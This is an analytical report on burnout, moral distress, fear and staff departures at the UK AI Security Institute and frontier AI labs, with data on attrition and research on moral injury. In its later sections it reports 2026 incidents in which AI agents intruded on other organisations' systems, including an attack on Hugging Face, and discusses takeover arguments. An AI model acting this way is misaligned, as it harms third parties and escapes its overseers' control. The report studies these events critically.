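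LinkedIn listed about 26,000 employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind in July. At the British national rate, nearly 700 of them would have work-related stress, depression or anxiety in an ordinary year. Most of the employees work in the United States, where the rate may differ. But the three companies could easily have a few dozen distressed employees even if frontier labs were no more stressful than other workplaces.

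### How many people leave anyway

Resignations need a similar comparison. At AISI, temporary contracts and the lower pay that Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention would lead some people to leave in any year. If 20 of 100 staff were on two-year contracts and left when those contracts expired, AISI would lose ten people a year even if nobody was unhappy.

The most useful public figures on the companies come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm. In a 2025 report on the technology workforce, it estimated how many new hires each lab still employed two years later. The last column below assumes that people leave at a steady rate.

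| Company | Hires still there after two years | Departures per year, if steady |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | About 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | About 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | About 18% |

SignalFire tracks careers with software that draws on public information, such as people's online profiles. The software can detect a job change, but not whether the person left because of fear, boredom, dismissal or a better-paid offer. The firm also invests in start-ups and uses its data to help them recruit, so a widely read report on talent advertises its services, though that is no reason to think its data is wrong. The figures are one investor's estimates, not company records, and they predate the incidents and resignations of 2026.

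If Anthropic still lost 11% of its staff a year, about 600 of its roughly 5,600 employees would leave annually, or 23 in a typical fortnight. Benton, Zarkesh and Coxon all left within about two weeks of each other. Their departures stood out for what the three said about leaving, not for their number. Together with Sharma, who left in February, they would make up less than 1% of a year's departures.

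However, most of those 600 would be engineers, recruiters, salespeople and others whose work has little to do with safety. A lab could have a normal overall departure rate while losing most of its safety researchers. This may have happened at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that its AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by August 2024.

At SignalFire's rate for OpenAI, a group of 30 would normally lose five or six people in a year. Losing 14 in one year would be very unlikely to happen by chance. If the losses took two years, about ten would be normal, and 14 would be much less unusual. Kokotajlo's figures are approximate, and he was a critic of the company. Some of the 14 may have moved to other teams instead of leaving. But this comparison is far more informative than a list of famous resignations, because it also counts the people who stayed.

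### Moves to rivals

Many prominent researchers leave for reasons with no clear connection to safety. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer and John Jumper both left Google for rival AI companies. Shazeer co-invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A count of leading researchers who left Google that summer would include both of them and Josh Engels, who left over safety.

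Someone who moves from one frontier lab to another is unlikely to be objecting to frontier AI itself, but the move alone does not show why they left. They may have wanted more money, more computing power, a new project or better colleagues, or they may have believed the new employer was safer. Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 after a dispute over safety and joined Anthropic.

Competition for staff also makes departures harder to interpret. A researcher who is worried about AI and has a large offer from a rival may leave because of the offer, then mention the worry when journalists ask. Another may have been worried for years but unable to afford to leave until an offer came. Both researchers' fears are real, but when they leave depends on the job market. A rise in resignations during a hiring boom is therefore weaker evidence of distress than the same rise when jobs are scarce.

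### The figures that are missing

The most useful record for AISI would be the number of staff absent with stress in each team each month, alongside the number employed. It would show whether absences rose after powerful models arrived in the spring or after the July incident, and whether cyber and biology staff were away more often than their colleagues.

Even that record would not show whether staff took leave because of overwork or alarm. Suppose four of 30 cyber staff had taken leave, compared with one of the other 70. The cyber team's rate would be about nine times as high, but the team had both seen frightening results and faced heavy demands on its time. AISI would need to compare the team with a group that faced the same deadlines without seeing the same results, such as engineers who maintain the testing software. At an institute this small, that group might have only ten people.

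The Cabinet Office publishes the number of days each department loses to sickness, including mental ill-health, but has no separate entry for AISI. In November 2025, a parliamentary question asked how many DSIT staff had been on mental health leave for six months or more, and why. The minister, Ian Murray, gave no number and referred to the published statistics, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2025). Those statistics classify an absence as long-term after 21 working days, so they do not distinguish a five-week absence from a six-month one. They also list medical categories such as mental ill-health, but not underlying reasons such as deadlines or fear.

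Monthly counts for small teams could identify individuals, but AISI could reduce that risk by publishing a total for the whole institute over two or three years and its average headcount for that period. Those two figures would be enough to repeat the calculation above with the actual number of cases.

For the companies, the key comparison is between the attrition rates of safety researchers and other researchers with similar pay and experience. Exit interviews could add people's reasons for leaving, though people who leave often soften their reasons to protect a reference or a friendship. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind hold most of this information, but none of them is known to publish it.

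## Research on burnout and moral distress in comparable jobs

Sickness and staffing figures cannot show whether deadlines, guilt or fear made somebody ill, but psychologists have studied similar strain in other jobs, especially in hospitals and the armed forces. Their work suggests that the strain from each should affect different people and ease under different conditions.

### What burnout means

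The World Health Organization (WHO) lists burnout in its classification of diseases as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. WHO's *Burn-out an "occupational phenomenon"* (2019) defines it as a syndrome "resulting from chronic workplace stress that has not been successfully managed". Its three dimensions are exhaustion, mental distance from the job or cynicism about it, and reduced effectiveness at work. WHO adds that the term should not be used to describe experiences in other areas of life. Under this definition, fear alone is not burnout, even if a researcher lies awake because she expects AI to kill her children and badly needs help.

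The term "burnout" goes back to 1974, when the psychologist Herbert Freudenberger described exhausted volunteers at aid organisations. *Job Demands–Resources Theory* (Bakker, Demerouti and Sanz-Vergel, 2023) quotes his observation that people lost motivation especially where "devotion to a cause or relationship fails to produce the desired results". Many AI safety researchers are in a similar position if they believe the dangers are growing faster than their ability to deal with them.

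Most studies measure burnout with the Maslach Burnout Inventory, a questionnaire that Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. They designed it for people who work with patients or clients, so one of its three scales covered a cold, detached attitude towards those people. A later version for all kinds of jobs measures cynicism towards the work itself instead. *Occupational Burnout Among Frontline Health Professionals in a High-Risk Area* describes a form with 15 statements, each rated from 0 ("never") to 6 ("every day"). Five concern exhaustion ("I feel exhausted after a day's work"), four concern cynicism ("I doubt the meaning of my work"), and six concern effectiveness. In that study, more than 13 points out of 30 counted as high exhaustion, and more than 9 out of 24 as high cynicism.

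AI researchers might score high on cynicism without being exhausted, because people who have concluded that stronger models endanger everyone will doubt the value of building them. Anyone using this questionnaire at a frontier lab would need to look at the exhaustion scores separately, or they could mistake a moral judgement for a symptom of burnout.

The questionnaire's designers also did not intend it for diagnosis, so no score reliably separates a tired employee from an ill one. Burnout scores also overlap with depression scores. Bakker and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) that found a correlation of 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two always rose and fell together. In *Revitalising burnout research* (2025), Demerouti and Bakker reply to critics who conclude that burnout is simply depression. They note that another meta-analysis found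 no conclusive evidence of the link, and argue that burnout differs because it starts at work. They also helped develop the leading theory of burnout, so they have a stake in the answer. The dispute matters for AISI because a colleague who says someone is "burned out" may be describing a depression that began at home.

Estimates of burnout rates vary with the definition. Bakker and colleagues give 10% of workers in European countries around 2015, while *Burnout subtypes in the German working population* puts the figure at 4–7%. At these rates, an office of 100 people would ordinarily have four to ten burned-out staff, most of them probably still at work.

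The three dimensions of burnout tend to have different consequences. In a meta-analysis that Bakker and colleagues describe, exhaustion was the best predictor of absence, and detachment was the best predictor of people leaving their jobs. In another study, which followed 6,000 Swedish employees for 44 months, exhaustion predicted sick leave of 90 days or more. The leave at AISI is consistent with exhaustion. The resignations at the labs fit detachment less well, since Benton and Engels left to do more work on the same problem.

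### How demands and resources lead to burnout

Job demands–resources theory, developed by Demerouti, Bakker and others, divides the features of any job into demands and resources. A demand is anything that requires sustained physical, mental or emotional effort and therefore puts strain on people, such as a deadline, a hard problem or upsetting material. A resource is anything that helps people reach their goals, cope with demands or learn, such as control over their work, help from colleagues or useful feedback.

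Heavy demands lead to exhaustion because people respond to them by trying harder. People can do this for a while, but if the demands continue and they do not recover in between, they use up their energy and their health may suffer.

A lack of resources leads mainly to disengagement. People who have some control, support and a chance to learn tend to become absorbed in their work and want to do it well. People without those things see less point in making an effort and distance themselves from the job.

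Resources also reduce the effect of demands. If two evaluators each have ten days to test a model, but only one can ask for another week or borrow a colleague, the other is more likely to end up exhausted.

Burnout can then make itself worse, in what Bakker and colleagues call a loss cycle. Exhausted people have more trouble concentrating, make careless mistakes and communicate badly, which creates more work for them and their coworkers.

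The evidence supports most of this, but demands may have a smaller effect than people expect. Bakker and colleagues report a meta-analysis of 57 samples (37,324 people) in which demands predicted later burnout and resources mainly predicted later engagement. Guthier, Dormann and Voelkle, in *Reciprocal Effects between Job Stressors and Burnout*, combined 48 studies that followed 26,319 people over time. They found that stressful conditions had only a small effect on later burnout. The reverse effect was larger: people who were already burned out later reported more stressful conditions, perhaps because they fell behind or because the same workload now felt heavier.

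The Financial Times' sources blamed burnout at AISI on tight schedules. They may have been right, but burned-out staff would also experience an ordinary schedule as tight. Guthier and colleagues caution that few of their studies used objective measures of stress or took measurements less than a year apart. An intense month of testing could exhaust someone without having much effect on such data.

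Long hours may also matter less than control over one's work. Bakker and colleagues describe a review of longitudinal studies in which the best-supported protective factors were support from colleagues and managers and control over one's work. The review found limited evidence that workload caused exhaustion and too little evidence to judge the effect of long working weeks. Personality matters too, and in another meta-analysis emotional stability was the most important predictor of exhaustion. This helps explain why one evaluator might fall ill when a colleague doing the same work does not.

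### Applying the theory to AISI and the labs

AISI's work has several features that the theory treats as risky. Companies decide when to release their models, so evaluators have limited control over their deadlines. The tasks require concentration, which Bakker and colleagues consider an especially important demand for scientists and software developers. Some of the results are frightening, which adds an emotional demand. In the summer of 2026, staff also dealt with a new director, a move between departments and the repairs after the July incident.

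They also have resources. Beaumont praised the camaraderie at the institute, and few jobs seem more important to the people who do them. Researchers have found that feeling their work is significant makes people more engaged. It may do less to protect them from exhaustion, since engagement overlaps somewhat with workaholism. Someone who thinks a missed flaw could kill people will find it hard to stop working at the end of the day. If the theory is right, burned-out evaluators at AISI should be exhausted but still committed, though a lack of control and support would eventually make them cynical too.

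Hospital accreditation may be the closest parallel to AISI's timetable. Outside inspectors judge a hospital against a standard, and staff have to prepare on top of their usual work. *Psychosocial Safety Climate Moderates the Effect of Demands of Hospital Accreditation* reports that the effect of these demands on staff depended on the psychosocial safety climate, meaning how far the organisation protects its workers' mental health. Unlike hospital staff, AISI's evaluators carry out the inspection rather than prepare for it. Hospitals also usually know the inspection date long in advance.

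The July incident could be part of a loss cycle. AISI admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider its rule on internet access as models improved, and the resulting repairs took two months. Tired people are more likely to fail to question an old assumption. A meta-analysis of 203 samples found that workers in more demanding conditions had more burnout, and that burnout was associated with more errors and other adverse events. But AISI did not blame fatigue for its mistake, and well-rested people also fail to revisit decisions that have worked before.

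The constant rush that Robinson described at OpenAI, and that Ethan Perez described at Anthropic, fits the theory well. Lab researchers have more money and computing power than AISI, but these give them little control over a race with other companies. Although a lab safety researcher may earn several times as much as an evaluator at AISI, one who cannot delay a release shares this problem.

Fear of human extinction does not clearly fit the theory. A shocking test result is part of the job, but the belief that AI may kill everyone is a view about the world that a person could also form by reading about AI in a newspaper.

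### Moral distress and moral injury

Research on moral distress began in health care. *Healthcare Workers and COVID-19-Related Moral Injury* describes it as the distress people feel when personal or institutional constraints stop them from doing what they believe is right. A nurse might see patients' care get worse because the ward is short of staff, and be unable to prevent it. Moral distress tends to occur alongside low job satisfaction, burnout and a wish to leave the job.

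Moral injury is more severe than moral distress and lasts longer. The psychiatrist Jonathan Shay introduced the term to psychology in 1994 to describe a "betrayal of what's right" by someone in authority when the stakes are high. *Acceptance and commitment therapy for moral injury* recounts how Brett Litz and colleagues widened it in 2009 to cover the lasting effects of doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates a person's deepest moral beliefs. A person can also suffer moral injury after learning about wrongs committed by others in their institution, according to *The role of measurement in moral injury care*. For example, an OpenAI employee who had no part in the attack on Hugging Face might still feel ashamed of it.

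An event can cause moral injury without putting the person in danger. Litz, Plouffe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Assessing the Syndrome of Moral Injury*, give the example of drone strikes, whose operators may be far from the people they kill. They call such events potentially injurious because not everyone who goes through one suffers lasting harm.

Litz and colleagues developed a questionnaire, the Moral Injury Outcome Scale, from interviews with 148 serving soldiers, veterans, clinicians and chaplains in several countries. They began with 34 statements and kept 14, some about shame and the rest about loss of trust. People first say whether the event that troubles them was something they did or failed to do, something they saw, or something that others did to them. They then rate their agreement with the 14 statements, for a maximum total of 56. *Association of potentially morally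 injurious events, moral injury and somatic symptoms* quotes two of the statements, "I blame myself" and "I lost trust in others".

Researchers have not settled on a score at which moral distress becomes moral injury. McNally (2026), in *Moral injury in animal care workers*, uses thresholds from a survey of American veterans, which count 26 to 30 points as moral distress and 31 or more as moral injury. *The prevalence and long-term effects of PTSD and moral injury*, a study of Swedish veterans, mentions an Australian sample in which probable moral injury began at 37.

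In September 2025 the American Psychiatric Association changed a category in its diagnostic manual from "Religious or Spiritual Problem" to "Moral, Religious, or Spiritual Problem", according to Harvard's *DSM recognizes moral injury, thanks to Human Flourishing Program research* (2025). Harvard's researchers had pressed for the change, which lets American clinicians record a moral problem as a reason for treatment. Moral injury is still not a diagnosis.

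#### How they differ from burnout and fear

Burnout comes from too much effort with too little support, while moral injury comes from what a person did, saw or suffered, so someone working 30 relaxed hours a week could have it. A person can also have both, like a nurse who is exhausted by a staff shortage and ashamed of the care she gave because of it.

People can be anxious about the future without feeling guilty. A shopkeeper with no connection to AI could be terrified by Benton's essay but would have no reason to feel responsible.

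These distinctions are harder to apply to people who build AI models, because their guilt depends on a forecast. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, and the catastrophe he feared had not happened. If it never happens, he may have done nothing wrong by working there. The questions in the Moral Injury Outcome Scale are about an event in a person's past, so a capability researcher who feels guilty about a possible future might have no event to report and could score low even if the guilt is severe.

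The incidents of July 2026 are an exception, because AI agents acted against real people and organisations. Staff at AISI and OpenAI who designed or approved those tests would have a specific event to describe.

### What studies of other workers found

The largest body of research on moral injury outside the armed forces concerns health workers, many of them working during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Prevalence of occupational moral injury and post-traumatic embitterment disorder*, a meta-analysis, found clinically relevant signs of moral injury in 45% of health professionals, with a plausible range of 36% to 54%. Across several occupations, 31% of people said they had violated their own moral beliefs at work, 48% had seen others do so, and 46% felt betrayed.

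*Moral injury is independently associated with suicidal ideation and suicide attempt* reports a far lower figure, with only 6.0% of 1,232 American veterans, health workers and first responders having probable moral injury. The survey was population-based, meaning the researchers tried to reach a cross-section of these groups and not just people keen to take part. In what appears to be the same survey, nearly half had experienced an event that could have caused moral injury, so most people who go through one seem to recover or cope. The comparison is reassuring for the labs but imperfect, because the veterans, at least, had left their old jobs, while capability researchers are still doing theirs.

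The 6% and 45% figures come from different questionnaires and different mixtures of occupations, and "clinically relevant signs" may be a looser standard than "probable moral injury". Surveys of volunteers can also attract people who have something to report. The gap between the figures is so wide that neither is a useful guide to how common moral injury is at a frontier lab.

The American survey suggests that moral injury can be serious. People with probable moral injury had 3.4 times the odds of recent suicidal thoughts, after the researchers allowed for other mental health problems, demographic differences and occupation. Their odds of ever having attempted suicide were 6.2 times as high. But the survey took place at one point in time, and some attempts may have happened before the moral injury.

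Working conditions seem to matter as well as single events. Scoglio, Stelson and colleagues (2024), in *A mixed-methods analysis of moral injury among healthcare workers*, surveyed 14,145 American health professionals between May and August 2020. They describe moral injury increasing as workers faced changing rules and shortages of staff and equipment. *Moral injury and mental health in healthcare workers*, a national study of US veterans' hospitals, links moral injury to organisational culture and to conditions that employers could change. It is less clear what causes what. Riedel, Kreh and colleagues (2022), in *A Scoping Review of Moral Stressors, Moral Distress and Moral Injury*, wrote that research had yet to identify the causes and consequences clearly. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Experience of Moral Suffering*, a review of studies of nursing and care home staff, found high levels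 of moral injury but also flaws in the studies' methods.

Health workers in the pandemic are a poor match for AI researchers. They saw patients die, risked infecting their families and often lacked basic equipment, while AI researchers mostly have comfortable offices, high pay and other job offers. Both groups feel responsible for lives in a system they cannot control, although the danger to life that AI researchers worry about is so far mostly hypothetical.

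#### Animal care workers

McNally's survey of animal care workers compares people who took part in something they thought was wrong with people who did not. Animal shelter staff tend to take the job because they love animals, but they sometimes have to kill healthy ones. An Anthropic employee who joined to make AI safe and now helps make it more powerful might recognise the conflict.

Of the 291 people in the survey, 29% said they had done or failed to do something against their moral code. Among them, 31.8% met the threshold for moral injury, compared with 12.0% of the others. Far more people reported having seen wrongdoing, but neither seeing it nor suffering from it was significantly linked to meeting the threshold. Difficulties in everyday life had a correlation of 0.34 with shame and close to zero with loss of trust.

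If the same pattern holds in AI, a person who feels guilty about building models should be worse off than one who is merely disillusioned with the chief executive. But McNally recruited people through social media and professional networks, and their average depression score was above the usual threshold for moderate depression, so they were probably more distressed than animal care workers in general. The survey also questioned people only once, so it cannot show that guilt caused the depression. Depressed people may be quicker to blame themselves for what happened.

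#### Closer comparisons

Some occupations resemble AI research more closely, though each in only one respect. Climate scientists study a danger that they expect to grow and cannot stop, but their work does not cause it. Nuclear weapons designers do contribute to a danger, but they work for governments that chose to have the weapons, and most know roughly what a bomb will do. Content moderators, who remove violent and abusive material from social media, see disturbing things every day, as some red-teamers do. The harm moderators see has already happened, while an evaluator usually sees what a model could do.

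Researchers have studied moral injury less in these jobs than among nurses and soldiers. A study of weapons scientists who had changed their minds about their work would be especially useful, because they would know whether guilt fades after someone stops contributing. Such a study would be hard to do because much of their work is secret.

### Predictions that could separate the causes

The research gives some idea of what to expect if deadlines, guilt or fear were the main cause of the reported strain.

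| Main cause | Who should suffer most | When the schedule eases | After leaving AI work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlines | Staff with heavy demands and little control, whatever they think about AI | Improvement, perhaps slow | Improvement, perhaps slow |
| Moral distress | People whose work makes models stronger | Little change | Improvement, though guilt about past work may remain |
| Fear of catastrophe | People who believe the argument, in any job | Little change | Little change |

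#### Deadlines

Exhaustion from deadlines should rise before a major release and fall afterwards. Demerouti and Bakker describe a weekly diary study in which employees had worse burnout symptoms in weeks when their workload or emotional demands were high, especially if they were already burned out. An evaluator might therefore feel better within days of finishing a test.

Full recovery would probably take longer. *Physical, psychological and occupational consequences of job burnout* notes that burnout is fairly stable over time, more so than engagement. Guthier and colleagues' results suggest that burned-out people also find an ordinary workload more stressful, so they could remain exhausted even after their manager relaxes the timetable. The 17 days without new models in September were probably too few to help anyone at AISI who was already ill. If those staff did not improve, that would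 be only weak evidence that deadlines were not the cause.

#### Guilt

Moral distress should be more common among people who train stronger models than among people who test them. The reported leave was at AISI, whose staff do not build the labs' products, so it does not fit that pattern. This seems to count against guilt as the main cause of the leave, but the companies do not publish their sickness records, so there could be many more cases among capability researchers that outsiders have not heard about.

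The prediction might fail even if guilt is common, because people who expect to feel guilty about making models stronger can refuse such jobs, and those who come to feel guilty can leave, as Coxon did. The capability researchers who remain may be those with the fewest moral objections. A survey could then find more distress among testers, even though the guilt comes from building models.

Job titles are an imperfect guide to how responsible people feel. An AISI evaluator who approved open internet access before the July incident may feel more responsible for actual harm than someone at Anthropic who made training slightly more efficient.

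People with moral distress should feel better after resigning, because the job no longer stops them from doing what they think is right. But resigning does not change what they have already done. Veterans can have moral injury years after they leave the armed forces, and a researcher could remain ashamed of helping to develop a technique that every lab now uses. Relief after leaving would therefore suggest moral distress or exhaustion, but lasting guilt could still come from the job.

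#### Fear

People who fear a catastrophe will probably keep fearing it wherever they work, because quitting does not make AI any safer. Liu reports that Engels, for example, had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, and that recent incidents had made him more worried. Engels turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI before he joined METR.

Engels is an imperfect test because he still studies dangerous AI for a living and made these comments as he changed jobs. Coxon would be a better one if he stays out of the industry. His fear may fade when he no longer sees each new model before the public does. It could also get worse, since he thinks being involved in the work helps people cope with feeling powerless.

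Fear should also depend less on work schedules. If an evaluator who had every weekend free in October was just as frightened as in July, overwork would be a poor explanation. But a bad test result might well increase the fear, and a convincing advance in alignment might reduce it, regardless of how rested the person was.

Researchers could test these predictions by surveying the same people every month, before and after major releases, with separate questionnaires on exhaustion, guilt and fear, and by following up with those who leave. They would again need a comparison group, because tired people may give gloomier answers to every question.

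### What helps

There is more evidence about what is associated with burnout than about what cures it. Demerouti and Bakker point out that even a study that follows people for years cannot prove that their working conditions caused their symptoms. Proving that requires experiments that change those conditions, which are very rare.

In a 2016 study by Holman and Axtell, representatives of an organisation's staff identified their most important tasks and the obstacles to them, then suggested how to improve the demands of their jobs and the resources available to them. Well-being improved. AISI's evaluators could do something similar and might identify obstacles that managers had not noticed, such as a slow approval process or a report that nobody reads.

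Employees can also adjust their own jobs in small ways, for example by asking for feedback or finding a quiet place to concentrate. Bakker and colleagues describe a meta-analysis which found that training programmes can teach people to do this, and they associate the changes with lower burnout and better performance. An evaluator has limited room for such changes when a company sets the deadline for the test.

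Counselling works on the person instead of the job. Demerouti and Bakker cite a review in which combining help for individuals with changes at work significantly reduced both exhaustion and cynicism, after four months and in much longer follow-ups. The result supports doing both, but it does not show how much each contributed. Someone who recovers with a counsellor's help and returns to the same impossible timetable could easily fall ill again, and a lighter timetable alone may not be enough for someone who is already burned out.

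Similarly, Guthier and colleagues found that burnout had more effect on later stress than stress had on later burnout, so they called for measures that help employees cope with their symptoms. The effect also varied with how much control and support workers had. In a press release from the German science news service idw, Dormann and Guthier advised employers to start with how managers behave. They wanted employees to be able to give feedback on their stress at any time, feel appreciated and have proper time to recover.

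AISI would not need the companies' agreement to give evaluators time off after a major test, rotate them out of the most disturbing work, or decline to test a minor model. Earlier access to models would give evaluators more control over their schedules, but only the companies can provide it. The counselling the Financial Times reported was a reasonable response to individual cases, but it would be a poor substitute for these changes if overwork was the cause.

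#### Remedies for guilt and fear

The evidence on treating moral injury is weaker. Litz and colleagues wrote in 2022 that no treatment could be shown to work without a standard way to measure the condition. Maguen and Griffin (2022), in *Research Gaps and Recommendations to Guide Research on Assessment, Prevention, and Treatment*, called moral injury among health workers and other civilians an important research gap. One approach is acceptance and commitment therapy, a talking therapy that helps people tolerate painful feelings and act on their values. For a capability researcher who believes the work is wrong, acting on those values might mean resigning.

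Employers may be able to prevent some moral distress by removing its cause. A lab could let staff refuse projects they object to, or give its safety team the power to delay a release. The studies of hospitals link moral injury to culture and working conditions, which makes it plausible that such changes would help, but the studies were not trials. If a lab created these powers and never let anyone use them, staff could feel betrayed and their distress could get worse.

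Fear of catastrophe is different again, because it could be accurate. Therapy can help people live with a real danger, as it does for patients with a serious illness, and a frightened evaluator who sleeps properly will probably do better work. But a counsellor has no special knowledge of AI, and could help the evaluator sleep without either of them knowing whether the model was dangerous.

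## How far insiders' fear is evidence of danger

The public is in much the same position as a counsellor who cannot tell whether an evaluator's fear is accurate. Few people can inspect an unreleased AI model, so most have to decide how far to trust those who can. A researcher's sincerity is only part of that decision, because even sincere fear is a poor guide to the danger if the researcher would have been just as terrified working on a harmless model.

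### What insiders can see

Lab staff use models before the public does and know the plans for the next ones. In late September 2026, OpenAI said it had held back a model more powerful than its latest release, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. OpenAI's researchers were in a better position to judge that model's abilities than outside critics, who had to guess.

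People who built their careers on making models stronger share the concern, and their jobs, unlike those of safety researchers, don't depend on AI being dangerous. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, his counterpart at Thinking Machines, signed Pacing the Frontier, the July letter. Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, said the labs were "very close" to AI that could beat the best people on almost every measure of intelligence.

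However, their private knowledge is mostly about what models can do. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so nobody has seen whether one would stay under control. Insiders who expect AI to take over AI research are extrapolating from work they see every day, but if they also expect the resulting systems to kill everyone, they are relying on an argument that anybody can read. They have little advantage in judging that argument over an outsider who has studied it.

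The science writer Philip Ball (2026) made a similar complaint about Jacob Coxon in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. When CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents. Ball objected that he could have told that story himself, without inside knowledge. This criticism of the answer is fair, but Coxon had also described Anthropic's expectations for its next models, which outsiders could not have known.

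Ian Bremmer, a political scientist, instead questioned Coxon's experience. In a reply reproduced in *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026), he was surprised that Coxon had reached "such a definitive conclusion" after only six weeks in the job. Coxon had in fact spent four months at Anthropic and about three years in total in pretraining research. Four months is still a short time to learn how a company makes decisions, but the objection doesn't apply to Evan Hubinger, who agreed with Coxon after almost a decade of work on the problem.

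Outsiders can examine the incidents of 2026 without relying on anyone's reputation. Hendrix (2026) noted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* that, by October, agents operated by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had intruded on other organisations' systems. These agents did harmful things nobody had asked for, as safety researchers had long feared AI systems would.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Ball quotes, drew a different lesson from the OpenAI case. The company had turned off safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Its engineers could have switched the model off at any time if they had been paying attention. On this account, the attack was a security failure, and the agents were never beyond control. That is only partly reassuring, because the argument for catastrophe does not depend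 on developers being careful. The incidents support the argument's early steps, in which AI systems act against their developers' wishes and people fail to notice, much more strongly than its later steps, in which the systems gain lasting power and nobody can stop them.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

A company that warns that its product could end the world is also advertising how powerful the product is. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". Seymour argues that the danger also gives companies a reason to carry on, since a conscientious company must stay ahead if a reckless rival would otherwise build the technology first.

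In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, an article for The Intercept, Lennard (2026) pointed out that the same people are likely to profit from both the AI boom and spending on AI safety. She also found it suspicious that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for a slowdown just as opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing. She thought talk of extinction let them avoid discussing the harms AI already causes.

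These objections apply better to chief executives than to employees. Seymour does not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger believe what they say, and Ball also thinks both were acting in good faith. Coxon had given up his Anthropic shares before he spoke to the press. Lennard herself mentions that AI stocks fell during the week of warnings, which would be odd if the warnings were advertising, though a few days of share prices are weak evidence about long-term investment.

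In videos for Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also insisted that their fears were not marketing. Their denial is weak evidence, since people who were marketing would deny it too. But they added that the labs celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution, and if so, warning the public is unlikely to help an employee get promoted.

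What executives say in private would be a better test. If they were exaggerating the danger to sell AI, they should sound calmer among colleagues than in public. Coxon reported the opposite in a post that Osterhout reproduces. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers phrase things "to sound sensible" in the press, but that he hears the same people express fear. This is one person's account of private conversations, so outsiders cannot easily check it.

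The Jerusalem Post, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic planned to warn investors in its share offering of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies have legal reasons to disclose even remote risks to investors, so the warning is poor evidence of either fear or salesmanship.

A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount a claim, but not to believe the opposite. Lennard's complaint about distraction mostly concerns what governments and the public should deal with first, and it could be right whether the risk of extinction is large or small.

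### Fear that came before the job

People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, and employers are probably more likely to hire them. Their fear may therefore come more from views they already held than from what they learned on the job.

An audience survey at Harvard shows how strong this kind of selection can be. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event began, attendees gave an average of 50.5% for the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. Differences in wording and date may explain some of the gap, but the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on AI and extinction, and they had presumably not seen any secret models.

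Josh Engels had long put the chance of losing control of AI above 20%, so much of his concern predates the incidents of 2026. Hubinger probably also began to worry well before today's models existed. That does not make either of them wrong, because someone who enters a field out of fear of a danger can still assess the evidence correctly.

Changes of mind are more informative, because selection does not easily explain them. Coxon and Aidan Clark of OpenAI, for example, came to doubt the pace of progress while working at a lab, and Engels grew more worried after the incidents. But researchers who become less worried rarely make the news, so the public hears mainly about changes in one direction.

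### A belief that colleagues share

Lab staff talk to one another, read the same forums and often know the same arguments. Seymour notes in Jacobin that people in AI safety and effective altruism, a movement about how to do the most good, have long discussed their "p(doom)", or probability of doom. If one persuasive researcher convinces 50 colleagues, a reader who treats their views as 51 separate opinions counts the same opinion 51 times. Doubters may also keep quiet if they expect to lose friends or status.

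Some people who are more alarmed than Hubinger share this concern. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would kill everyone. Yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the book's website, says that many people in Silicon Valley trade these probabilities "a bit like baseball cards", often with little connection to reality.

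People can also agree because they have seen the same evidence. Doctors at one hospital all believe that smoking causes cancer, and nobody dismisses this as groupthink, because outsiders can check the studies. Outsiders can similarly check the incident reports on AI agents, but they can't check an insider's general impression that the next model will be frightening.

Staff at rival companies have reached similar conclusions, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached them separately. Researchers often move between the labs, as Coxon did, and take their beliefs with them. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, has been outside the labs since he left Google in 2023. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* reports that Hinton told the BBC's Newsnight that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable". Hinton has less to gain from a lab's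 success than its employees do, but he has heard the same arguments.

In that essay, published in Prospect, Ball argues that the industry has set the terms of the debate. He was dismayed that journalists had asked so little about where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and blamed an assumption that the people who make a technology know best.

### Skill at building and skill at forecasting

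Training a model and predicting its effect on the world are different skills. Ball cites Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate, whose forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so bewildered people who develop drugs. Readers who doubt an AI expert's optimistic forecasts about medicine have similar reasons to doubt an AI expert's forecasts about extinction.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, cite sociological research predicting that those closest to a technology will be more uncertain about it than people one step removed. They also advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake.

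Some researchers try to get around the problem by also asking skilled forecasters. In a small pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) put the same questions to eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. One question was how likely the pace of AI progress would be to more than triple if AI matched top human researchers. But superforecasters built their record on events that happen often enough to score, such as elections. Nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, which weakens low estimates of that risk as much as high ones.

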